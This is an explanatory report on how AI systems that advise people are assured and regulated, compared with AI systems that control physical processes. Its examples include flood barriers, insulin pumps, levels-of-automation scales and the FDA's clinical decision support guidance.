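# Assurance of AI that advises people and AI that controls physical processes

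## Advice, control and assurance

Artificial intelligence (AI) now takes part in decisions that affect people's safety, either by advising people or by controlling physical processes. An advisory system gives its output, such as a storm forecast, a warning in a car or a mark on a medical scan, to a person who decides whether to act on it. A control system acts on a physical process without a person first approving each action, for example by steering a car, dosing a drug or closing a flood barrier. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that such a system is acceptably safe in its stated use. The evidence differs between the two because a control system's error, unlike a wrong forecast, can hurt someone without first passing through a person's judgement.

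### Three pairs of systems

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult several computer models, some of them AI, before they issue a forecast. Wallace Hogsett of the center explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that forecasters use the AI models as guidance alongside their older tools. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Forecasters still interpreted the AI model's output before they told the public anything.

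A forecast can also trigger a physical action. The Maeslant Barrier protects the Rotterdam area with two gates, each 210 metres wide, which fill with water and sink to the river bed. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public-works agency that runs the barrier, reports in *Maeslant Barrier* that the gates close automatically when the predicted water level exceeds 3 metres above the national datum near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. The software company CGI built the computer that recalculates the expected levels every ten minutes and starts the closure. A team monitors the process and can intervene, but its approval is not required.

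London has a similar barrier and similar forecasts, but a person decides whether to close it. The Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier* describes forecasts of dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead and a mathematical matrix of river flow, tide and surge that guides the decision. No single water level triggers a closure, and a Duty Controller makes the final decision. One of the barrier's forecasters states in the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015) that the forecasters inform that decision but do not make it.

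A car's lane-departure warning and lane-keeping system can use the same camera and image processing to find the painted lines. The warning buzzes when the car drifts across a line, while the lane-keeping system turns the wheel. If the software mistakes a seam of tar for a lane line, the warning gives the driver a pointless buzz, but the lane-keeping system can steer the car toward the next lane before the driver understands what is happening.

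In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both AI that advises and AI that controls. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers programs that direct a clinician's attention to suspicious parts of an image, such as a spot on a mammogram. Under the rule, whose text FindLaw reproduces, such a program does not replace review by a qualified radiologist. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates an insulin dose from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver it. Insulin software that takes in glucose data and only recommends a change of treatment has a separate US device class, which Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* reproduces.

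### Sensing, deciding and acting

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For example, a barometer senses air pressure, and the "understand" step is the calculation that turns the pressure into an altitude. For most purposes, that step can be grouped with sensing. "Decide" means only that a calculation selects one course of action. An actuator, such as the motor on the steering column, the insulin pump or the valves that flood the Maeslant gates, then changes the physical world. An advisory system carries out the early steps and presents its output on a screen or as a sound, and a person does the rest.

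In a closed loop, a system measures the results of its actions and uses them to adjust what it does next. For example, an insulin dose lowers the patient's glucose, the sensor reports the lower value, and the controller cuts the next dose. In an open loop, the system carries out a setting or an instruction and does not use measurements of the result to correct it. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump can work either way. In the version that the FDA (2025) cleared, manual mode is open loop, with the dosing algorithm switched off, and automated mode is closed loop, with the algorithm setting insulin delivery from recent glucose values.

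A closed loop corrects many small errors by itself, but it can also make the effects of an error worse. In an automated insulin system, for example, if the glucose sensor keeps reading too high, the controller keeps adding insulin while the patient's true glucose level falls.

The loop also matters for testing. A hurricane does not respond to its forecast, so a meteorologist can run a new model on decades of recorded weather and compare its output with what happened. Recorded driving is less useful for testing a car that steers itself, because the recorded view of the road depends on how the human driver steered. The system under test might have steered differently and so had a different view.

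The Maeslant Barrier falls between these cases because closing its gates changes the water level at Rotterdam but not the wind or the open sea. Advice can also form a feedback loop, through people. When a doctor treats a condition that a program found, the treatment changes the patient's next scan, though this loop is slower and depends on the doctor's judgement.

### Authority over a decision and authority over an actuator

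People often confuse decision authority with physical authority. A system has decision authority when its conclusion stands without a person reviewing it, and physical authority when it can move an actuator. The Maeslant computer has both, and a hurricane model has neither.

IDx-DR has decision authority but does not control a physical process. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye, and returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first device with US authorisation to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It is still an advisory system by the definition above, because a doctor has to pass on the result and the patient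 has to keep the appointment.

Prescriptions show how a program can gain decision authority with no change to its code. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a state pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, which the article treats as one of the pilot's safeguards. The state medical board objected that the program would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that in phase one a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The program therefore advises during that phase and starts to decide once case-by-case approval ends, although a pharmacist still dispenses the tablets and the patient still takes them.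 Utah has since approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

Physical authority without decision authority is older and more familiar. The Thames Barrier's machinery lifts 3,300-tonne gates, but only after the Duty Controller has decided to raise them.

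Physical authority and decision authority create different problems for assurance. Physical authority shortens the time between an error and the harm. A pump can deliver a dangerous dose in much less time than a missed case of retinopathy takes to cause loss of sight. Decision authority removes a human check, whose effectiveness depends on the person making it. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), by the safety engineer John McDermid, lists time, knowledge and skill as the conditions for overriding a system, and adds that the knowledge should come from outside the system. A radiologist can look at the whole scan, including parts the system has not marked. A hurricane forecaster has physics-based models whose errors differ from those of the AI models. A clinic using IDx-DR may have no independent source of knowledge, since the FDA summary that Innolitics republishes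 allows operators with no previous experience of imaging eyes. Where the person knows only what the system has reported, McDermid warns that human control may be illusory, and the system itself then needs more assurance.

Removing the person can also be a safety measure. CGI puts the human error rate at one decision in 1,000, while the Maeslant Barrier could tolerate no more than one wrong decision to stay open in 100,000. On those figures, a human controller would be a hundred times too unreliable. But a single error rate for all human decisions is crude, since the rate changes with time, knowledge and practice. The British kept their Duty Controller. Experience will not settle the matter soon, because the Thames Barrier closed against floods only 221 times between 1982 and November 2025, far too few to distinguish an error rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

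### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and severity is how bad the harm would be. The risks the FDA lists for insulin controllers include inappropriate drug delivery, lost communication with the pump or sensor, and latent software flaws. Both dosing errors are severe. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, too little can let acids build up in the blood, and either can kill. At the Maeslant Barrier, failing to close in a storm surge is worse than closing needlessly, because it floods a populated province, whereas a needless closure holds up shipping at a cost of millions of euros.

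A safe state is a condition in which the process can be left without harm. For a self-driving car it is usually a stop at the side of the road, and the University of York post points out that the car may have to keep working for only a few tens of seconds to get there. A ship may need several days to reach port. An insulin pump has no such state, because a patient who depends on it cannot go without insulin for long. The FDA therefore requires makers to show that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication fails, and a pump that switched off would not meet that requirement.

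A safety function is an action that a system must perform to prevent harm, such as closing the flood gate when the predicted water level passes the limit. Its integrity level is a grade for how reliably the system must perform it.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For a self-driving car, it might be motorways with visible lane markings, in daylight and dry weather. If it starts to snow, the car is outside its domain even though it is on the same motorway. McDermid and colleagues therefore want developers to plan how the system will enter and leave its domain safely, and to show that it stays safe outside the domain wherever handing control back to a person isn't feasible. Advisory systems have domains too; for example, the FDA summary for IDx-DR specifies a single model of camera.

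Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need in real conditions. For the insulin controller, an engineer might verify the software by feeding it an artificial glucose trace and comparing each commanded dose with the specified one. This test doesn't show whether the specified doses are good for patients. The FDA also requires clinical data from the population that will use the device, and a human factors study to show that intended users can operate it safely. A controller can pass verification and still fail validation if, for example, its specification is based on a mistaken understanding of how children absorb insulin.

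An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. The Maeslant computer shows why engineers need an argument as well as test results. CGI estimated that testing alone would take at least 2,000 years to prove the reliability that the barrier required, so the company relied on fault tree analysis, inspections of the design and code, two fault-tolerant computers and structured testing. Fault tree analysis works backward from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. None of these measures proves the claim alone, so engineers have to explain in the assurance case why they suffice together.

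### Why learned models are hard to specify

The Maeslant computer follows written rules. Its developers wrote more than 2,500 pages of technical design requirements and more than 400,000 lines of code. An assessor of this kind of software can pick a requirement, find the code that implements it and run a test that would expose a mistake. The FDA builds on the same practice when it asks makers of insulin controllers for a traceability analysis showing that they have adequately controlled every hazard and validated every control in the final design.

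An assessor can trace much less in a learned model because its behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. As McDermid and colleagues put it, "the objectives are not directly defined". For example, nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light, which is largely why developers train a model to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The training examples take the place of the missing specification, and none of the millions of numbers in the finished model corresponds to a written requirement.

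Developers can still specify a learned component's observable performance, and the York method asks them to set performance and robustness requirements for each one. They might require the model to detect 99 in 100 pedestrians at 50 metres, in both rain and sunshine. Such a requirement is testable, but it doesn't specify which pedestrians the model will miss. If the misses are random, the model will probably detect the pedestrian in the next camera frame. But a model that consistently misses people in wheelchairs makes the system dangerous to them on every journey, and the overall rate may hardly show it.

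In weather forecasting, too, AI models are harder to understand than the conventional ones. A conventional model solves equations of the atmosphere that a physicist can read, while an AI model estimates the coming weather from relationships it has learned in decades of past data. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros, adding that the same is true when they get one wrong. Forecasters can tolerate this more easily than a car's passengers can, because they can compare other models and see within days which forecast was right. According to Hogsett, the center's official forecast has also been more skilful over many storms than any single model.

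Learned models also strain older methods because their behaviour depends on how well the training data match the conditions of use. Success at one task is weak evidence about another. The DeepMind model that best predicted the path of Isaias predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast did. McDermid and colleagues ask developers to check whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and then to test the model on realistic but difficult data not used in its development. Those tests can reveal a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not a condition missing from both the training and test data, such as a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected them.

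Control makes the matching harder, because in a closed loop the system helps create the conditions it is used in. Recordings of careful drivers mostly show the road from the middle of the lane. If a model trained on them makes a small steering error, the car moves nearer the edge, where the model has fewer training examples, and its next error may be larger. A model that only warns the driver can make the same first error, but the driver's steering brings the car back to the middle.

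McDermid and colleagues concede that their method, like the published standards, does not fix precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

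## Where advice ends and control begins

How much evidence a system needs depends partly on how much of the work people still do. Engineers express this as a level of control, a grade for how much of the deciding and acting the system does in place of people. They have written many scales of these levels since the 1970s, and the scales differ on where advice ends.

### Ten levels and four functions

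Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 for undersea teleoperation, which means operating underwater machines from a distance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the later scales back to it. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed in 2000, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help.
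2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

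On this scale, control begins between levels 5 and 6, because a level 6 system can act without the person's approval. If the person is distracted, the proposed action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. The two levels can look almost identical on a screen, since both show a proposed action and a button.

The scale suits a choice between actions, but many AI systems never propose an action. A hurricane model produces a storm track, which has no natural place among the ten levels. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision-making and action implementation. Each function can have its own level of automation. The four functions correspond to the sense, understand, decide and act steps of McDermid and colleagues. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the four functions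 as the starting point for its own scale.

A hurricane model is highly automated in analysis and has no part in decision or action. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina, is highly automated in both analysis and decision. An insulin pump in automated mode is highly automated in all four functions. An assessor who rates each function separately can see that IDx-DR and the hurricane model are both advisory but differ in how much they leave a person to judge.

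### Levels for driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. *Relational Archetypes* (2026) groups these levels into no automation (level 0), assisted driving (levels 1 and 2) and automated driving (levels 3 to 5). At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at level 2 it controls both. According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a person must continuously supervise partial automation (level 2), whereas conditional automation (level 3) handles all driving tasks within defined scenarios and returns control when it needs a person. At level 4 the car can reach a safe state without that person's help, and at level 5 it can do so on any road and in any conditions a human driver could manage.

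SAE's main boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. It does not separate advice from control. A level 1 car that holds its own speed is already a control system, because it works the throttle without the driver's approval. Even a level 0 car can have automatic emergency braking, which SAE leaves out of the grade because it acts only for a moment. The software still moves an actuator without anyone's approval.

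### Levels for aviation

EASA grades AI by authority, meaning the ability to decide without the other party's approval. Its March 2024 concept paper set out levels 1 to 3 and gave guidance for the lower two. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper for comment. It extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and also has a level 0. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes level 0 as automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision. The 2024 paper also divides the levels into sub-levels and states the authority left to the user at each one. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the proposed issue, gives the same sub-levels.

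| EASA level | What the system does | Authority left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Level not in the 2024 paper |
| 1A | Improves the information that the user sees | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions while the user supervises | Partial |
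| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

EASA's line between support and automatic action falls between levels 1B and 2A. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a finalist in EASA's 2026 competition for AI systems, a program that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions, which would place the program at level 1B. EASA's example of level 2A is an automatic landing that the pilot can break off. A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot belongs at level 2B, and a fleet of drones whose operator ends a flight after an alert belongs at level 3A.

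The line between advice and control is less firm than the table suggests. EASA's overview states that at level 1 the user carries out every action, but a later note in the same paper allows automatic action at level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the grade, because the system has no power to decide. An AI graded level 1 may therefore still send its output to the actuators. EASA is more cautious elsewhere. Applicants in doubt must assume the higher level, and a system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches.

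The scales give very different ratings to a car that steers and brakes while the driver watches. Sheridan and Verplank's scale places it above the level at which the machine needs a person's approval to act. SAE classes it as assisted driving. Under EASA's definitions, if they applied to cars, it would probably be level 2A, which leaves full authority with the driver.

### Five tests

The same car can count as assistance or control depending on the scale used, so an assessor needs to ask about the facts rather than rely on the label. Five questions cover most of those facts.

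The plainest is who executes the action, because a system that acts for itself can do harm before anyone has noticed its error.

An assessor should then ask whether the person has the information to check the advice independently. McDermid's condition that a person overriding the system needs knowledge from outside it applies here. A doctor who sees only the recommended dose can check that it looks normal, but also needs the patient's weight, kidney results and a dosing table to check that it suits the patient.

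Information about a system is useless to a supervisor who has no time to act on it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers have to set its limits in advance. Many systems fall between fuel injection and a two-day storm forecast, leaving enough time for an alert person to respond but too little for one who has looked away.

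A check made after an action is still useful if someone can undo the action. Nobody can undo an injection, but Manheim and Homewood point out that banks sometimes discover fraud after a payment and reverse it.

The remaining question is whether the developer's safety argument relies on the person catching errors. If a developer concedes that a program is wrong once in 100 cases but argues that this is acceptable because clinicians will notice, the developer has to produce evidence of how reliably clinicians notice. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools in its conference paper. A tool may need no qualification (formal approval) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on a safety-related output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

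The table applies the five tests to a program that suggests a drug dose, an airliner's collision-avoidance instruction and a car that steers itself under a driver's supervision.

| Test | Drug-dose suggestion | Collision-avoidance instruction | Supervised self-steering car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who executes the action? | Clinician | Pilot, on most aircraft | Car |
| Is there information for an independent check? | Yes: records, blood tests, dosing tables | Very little | Yes, if the driver is watching the road |
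| Is there time to use it? | Usually minutes or hours | Seconds | Sometimes less than a second |
| Can someone undo the action? | Before the patient takes the drug; only partly afterwards | Rarely in time | Until the car hits something |
| Does the safety argument count on the person catching errors? | Yes | No, it counts on the pilot complying | Yes |

The dose suggestion is advice by every test, as long as the hospital keeps it that way. If the ordering software fills in the suggested dose and the clinician has 40 prescriptions to sign, the clinician still has the information needed to check the dose but no longer has the time.

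The collision-avoidance instruction is advice by only one of the five tests, which is that the pilot carries it out. The equipment tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells the pilot to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Pilots train to respond within about five seconds and to follow the instruction even if an air traffic controller has ordered something else. At night or in cloud, they have almost nothing to check it against. The other aircraft may also have received a matching instruction to go the opposite way, so a pilot who disobeys can steer toward it, and this has caused accidents. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. That changes who executes the action but barely changes the other four answers, which suggests that the equipment needs most of the assurance of a control system even when a pilot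 carries out the instruction.

The self-steering car has the opposite mismatch. It moves the wheel, yet its safety depends on human vigilance as much as the dose program's does, and the human has far less time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. At 110 kilometres an hour, a steering error that points it two degrees off course takes it over the line in about 0.8 seconds.

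The answers can also change while the software stays the same. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger being able to take over in heavy rain. If the operator later uses the car to carry children, nobody in it can take over.

### What a human check is worth

A simple model puts a number on the person's contribution. Suppose that a system makes N recommendations, that a share *e* of them are wrong, and that the person acts on a share *m* of the wrong ones. Then:

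harmful actions = N × *e* × *m*

If 1% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, there are ten errors. A person who misses 10% of the errors acts on one of them, and a person who misses 60% acts on six. A system that carries out its recommendations automatically acts on all ten, because *m* is 100%. For a self-steering car, N should count the situations in which a wrong manoeuvre could do harm rather than individual steering commands, since the car issues many commands every second.

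The formula treats *e* and *m* as separate numbers, but in practice they affect each other. Suppose eight of the ten errors are absurd doses, which the doctor always catches, and two are plausible ones, which the doctor always misses, so two patients receive a wrong dose. An update that removes all eight absurd errors cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.2%, but two patients still receive a wrong dose because the doctor now misses every error that remains. A developer who reports only *e* would overstate the benefit.

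Practice affects *m* as well. In the University of York post, McDermid warns that skills fade when people rarely use them and gives highly automated driving as an example. A driver who rarely steers may notice an error in time but still correct it badly.

People also override output that was correct. Let *v* be the share of correct recommendations that the person replaces with a harmful action. The total becomes:

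harmful actions = N × [*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *v*]

Take the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 990 are correct, and let the person spoil 0.5% of those, or about five. If the person misses 10% of the system's errors, the total is about six, which beats the ten harmful actions of automatic execution. If the person misses 60%, the total is about eleven and the check has made matters slightly worse. Removing the person lowers the number of harmful actions when:

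(1 − *e*) × *v* > *e* × (1 − *m*)

The person should be removed from the process when they spoil correct outputs more often than they catch wrong ones. A better system makes this more likely. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, only one recommendation in the 1,000 is wrong. Even the careful person who catches 90% of errors then prevents 0.9 harmful actions on average and still causes about five, so a check that was worth having at an error rate of 1% now causes more harmful actions than it prevents.

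This reasoning supports the rule that pilots must follow collision-avoidance instructions. Pilots have little information and only seconds to act, so they would catch few errors and could easily override a correct instruction. The same reasoning explains CGI's case for leaving people out of the decision to close the Maeslant Barrier. The computer should err so rarely that a person would have far more chances to override a correct decision than to catch a wrong one.

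Counting harmful actions is also too crude when they differ in severity. Suppose a nurse catches nine wrong doses and needlessly blocks 20 correct ones. By count, the hospital should remove the nurse. But if each wrong dose would have done ten times as much harm as blocking a correct one, the nurse prevents 90 units of harm and causes 20. An assessor therefore has to weight both sides of the inequality by severity. Removing the person can also add risks, for example if the system makes many more decisions because nobody has to approve them.

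### Oversight and control

The model covers only a person who can step in before the harm. Many arrangements that organisations call human oversight don't put anyone in that position. Manheim and Homewood distinguish human control of an AI system from human oversight of it. Control takes place before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives organisations a reason to avoid future ones. A radiologist who reads a scan before the patient gets a result exercises control. A hospital committee that reviews last year's missed cancers exercises oversight, which can help those patients only if the hospital can still call them back.

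The distinction between control and oversight comes partly from research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight means watching what others do. On this view, oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. An alarm that reports strange behaviour in a patient's pump protects the patient only if someone can stop the pump; otherwise it just records the behaviour.

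Engineers can control a system by setting limits in advance, such as the dose ranges of an infusion pump, so that no person need be involved when it acts. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), "human-in-command" means that people define the goals, safety limits and thresholds for calling in a human, and the AI works within them. EASA's proposed issue goes further with "delegated oversight". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an independent system would replace the watching human at level 3. On Manheim and Homewood's definitions, delegated oversight would be technical control, despite its name, and its safety would depend on how well engineers had foreseen the situations in which it must act.

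The boundary between oversight and control is unclear. Manheim and Homewood define oversight as something that happens after the fact or at the level of policy, but they also describe an "active" oversight in which a person watches in real time and intervenes. A supervising driver does this and could count as exercising either oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood accept some of this ambiguity in their example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. Although the inspector does the same work either way, a manager can describe the inspector as part of the system, which makes the inspection a control, or as someone outside it, which makes the inspection oversight.

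Despite the problem of definition, a developer should still name the risk that each human role addresses, when the person acts, what makes the role workable and how it can fail. Without that account, a person who only approves a predetermined result provides what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". EASA's conference paper also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

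### Whether levels describe the right thing

Some researchers object to using levels at all. They argue that a level describes the machine, while safety depends on how the machine and the person work together. Manheim and Homewood report criticisms that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed in 2024, including that levels neglect changes in context, people's trust in the system and their loss of awareness of the situation. Manheim and Homewood trace these faults to a common picture of work as a single loop of observing, orienting (making sense of the situation), deciding and acting, with a person either inside or outside the loop. Levels mostly describe who decides and who acts, but many failures begin when the person misunderstands what is happening.

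A level can also hide the order of work. *Humanwashing* (2026) asks whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's own contribution, and whether the machine needs a positive instruction to proceed. One radiologist might read a scan and then look at the program's marks, while another sees the marks first. Both receive a suggestion and make the decision, so both programs would sit at level 4 of the ten-level scale. But only the first radiologist forms an opinion before the program can influence it, so comparing that opinion with the program's marks is a better independent check.

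Defenders of levels can reply that the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens already include information analysis, so an assessor can record that a machine does most of the interpreting even where a person decides. They can also point to newer scales that describe the person as well. A five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts for AI agents, names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For software engineering, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates authority to carry out a task from authority to divide it up, to start it and to change how people and AI work together.

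EASA's grades also include some joint work. Level 2B requires the pilot and the system to share an understanding of the situation and to reallocate tasks as it changes. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by authority and uses the impact on safety as an additional criterion.

These replies justify keeping levels to sort systems, which regulators need to do to decide what to ask of each applicant. But a system's level is not evidence that a particular person can catch a particular error. EASA assigns a fixed level based on the system's highest capability, so a virtual co-pilot is rated 2B both in a quiet cruise and during an engine failure, when the human pilot may have no attention left to supervise it.

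## Rules for software that advises doctors and forecasters

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises doctors from the FDA's rules for medical devices, on condition that the doctor can review the reasons for the advice. Weather forecasting has no comparable test for software. Its rules concern who may issue a warning, and each forecasting centre decides for itself which models are good enough to use.

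### The four criteria in US law

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. This guidance is not binding, but developers use it to predict what the agency will do. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one dated 6 January.

Software is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

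1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

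The first two criteria concern inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that analyses that stream is a device. The FDA accepts that the two kinds of input lie on a continuum. Programs that mark mammograms or screen photographs of the retina fail criterion 1 even if a doctor carefully reviews their output.

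Criterion 3 excludes software that advises patients or their carers, and software that gives the professional a specific output or directive instead of options to weigh.

Criterion 4 comes closest to requiring an independent check. The FDA recommends that developers tell the professional what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and which of the patient's data were missing or corrupted. Two of its examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program can be exempt because it supplies the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows each drug's warnings. The depression program leaves these out, so it is a device. A developer could therefore change whether a program counts as a device by changing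 what it displays, without changing the ranking method.

Disclosure lets doctors check for errors, but it isn't evidence that they catch them. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases". An FDA official said at a town hall in March that the agency had no specific recommendations on what such testing should include (transcript published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A developer can thus qualify for the exemption without measuring the share of wrong recommendations that doctors act on.

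### Paired examples

The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of programs that differ in one respect. In each row below, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against the first program, but it regulates the second.

| Software that the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it under regulation | Criterion it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
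| Directs patients with chronic back pain to conservative care or a surgeon | Directs patients with acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Drafts a report and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself | 1 |

The programs in the left-hand column are often called exempt, but they remain devices in law because each gives a single output and so fails criterion 3. Under its policy of "enforcement discretion", the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, treats such software as falling outside the definition of a device, which the guidance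 text does not support. The difference matters to a developer because the agency can withdraw its discretion later, as the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

The 24-hour heart program fails criterion 4 because the doctor has too little time to consider the basis of the prediction. But 24 hours is not a general cut-off. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA told the town hall that software can warn of harm within 24 hours and still pass. The result depends on how soon the doctor must decide. For example, a doctor may have an evening to check a warning that a drug due the next morning could interact with another, but almost no time to check a warning of an imminent heart attack.

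The setting does not determine whether software is a device either. Software in an intensive care unit can meet all four criteria, but an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if it uses only the patient's record. The boundary between these cases is vague. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and a developer whose program predicts heart attacks over the next seven days would struggle to tell from the examples whether the program is a device.

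### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The criteria have not changed since 2016, but the FDA now interprets some of them more generously. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list. It also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed criterion 3. The new guidance drops both statements and adds the policy of discretion, whose examples include several risk scores.

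Other changes are smaller. In 2022 the FDA limited "medical information about a patient" to what professionals would normally discuss with each other or with the patient. Other information can now qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. The agency also asks developers to describe their methods in as much detail as suits the user and to avoid information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change to the disclosure requirements because the 2022 version seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets.

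The FDA discussed automation bias and time pressure under criterion 3 in 2022 but removed that discussion in January, and commentators disagree about why. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) concludes that the agency was giving the two factors less weight so that more software would escape regulation. Cooley and Covington conclude that it only moved them to criterion 4.

The guidance text supports Cooley and Covington. Under criterion 4, the FDA says it considers both the level of automation and how time-critical the decision is. It defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, and says the bias grows in urgent situations because the user can't weigh other information. The 6 January version still mentioned time pressure once under criterion 3, which an article in the National Law Review suggested was an oversight. The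 FDA deleted that mention on 29 January.

The move may even make time pressure a bigger obstacle for developers. The new discretion for single recommendations applies only to a failure of criterion 3. Urgent software fails criterion 4, so its developer can't rely on that discretion, even when the right answer is obvious.

### Arguments over the looser line

Supporters of the change argue that the old rule made software worse. Covington explains that developers seemed to have to list several options for every situation, even where good practice allowed only one. Inferior treatments added to satisfy a regulator do not help a doctor. Covington also reports that many people thought the FDA went beyond what Congress intended by putting great weight on the plural "recommendations" in the statute.

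Cooley goes further and questions the limit on software for urgent decisions. Doctors make such decisions throughout their work, and the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is weak evidence for a rule that covers all of medicine. But the paper's age doesn't show that doctors are immune to the bias, and finding out would take experiments on doctors.

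According to the National Law Review, the FDA defended its 2022 positions in January 2025, when it denied a formal petition against them, but relaxed some of them a year later without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger call that unusual for changes of this size. They think the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They particularly worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

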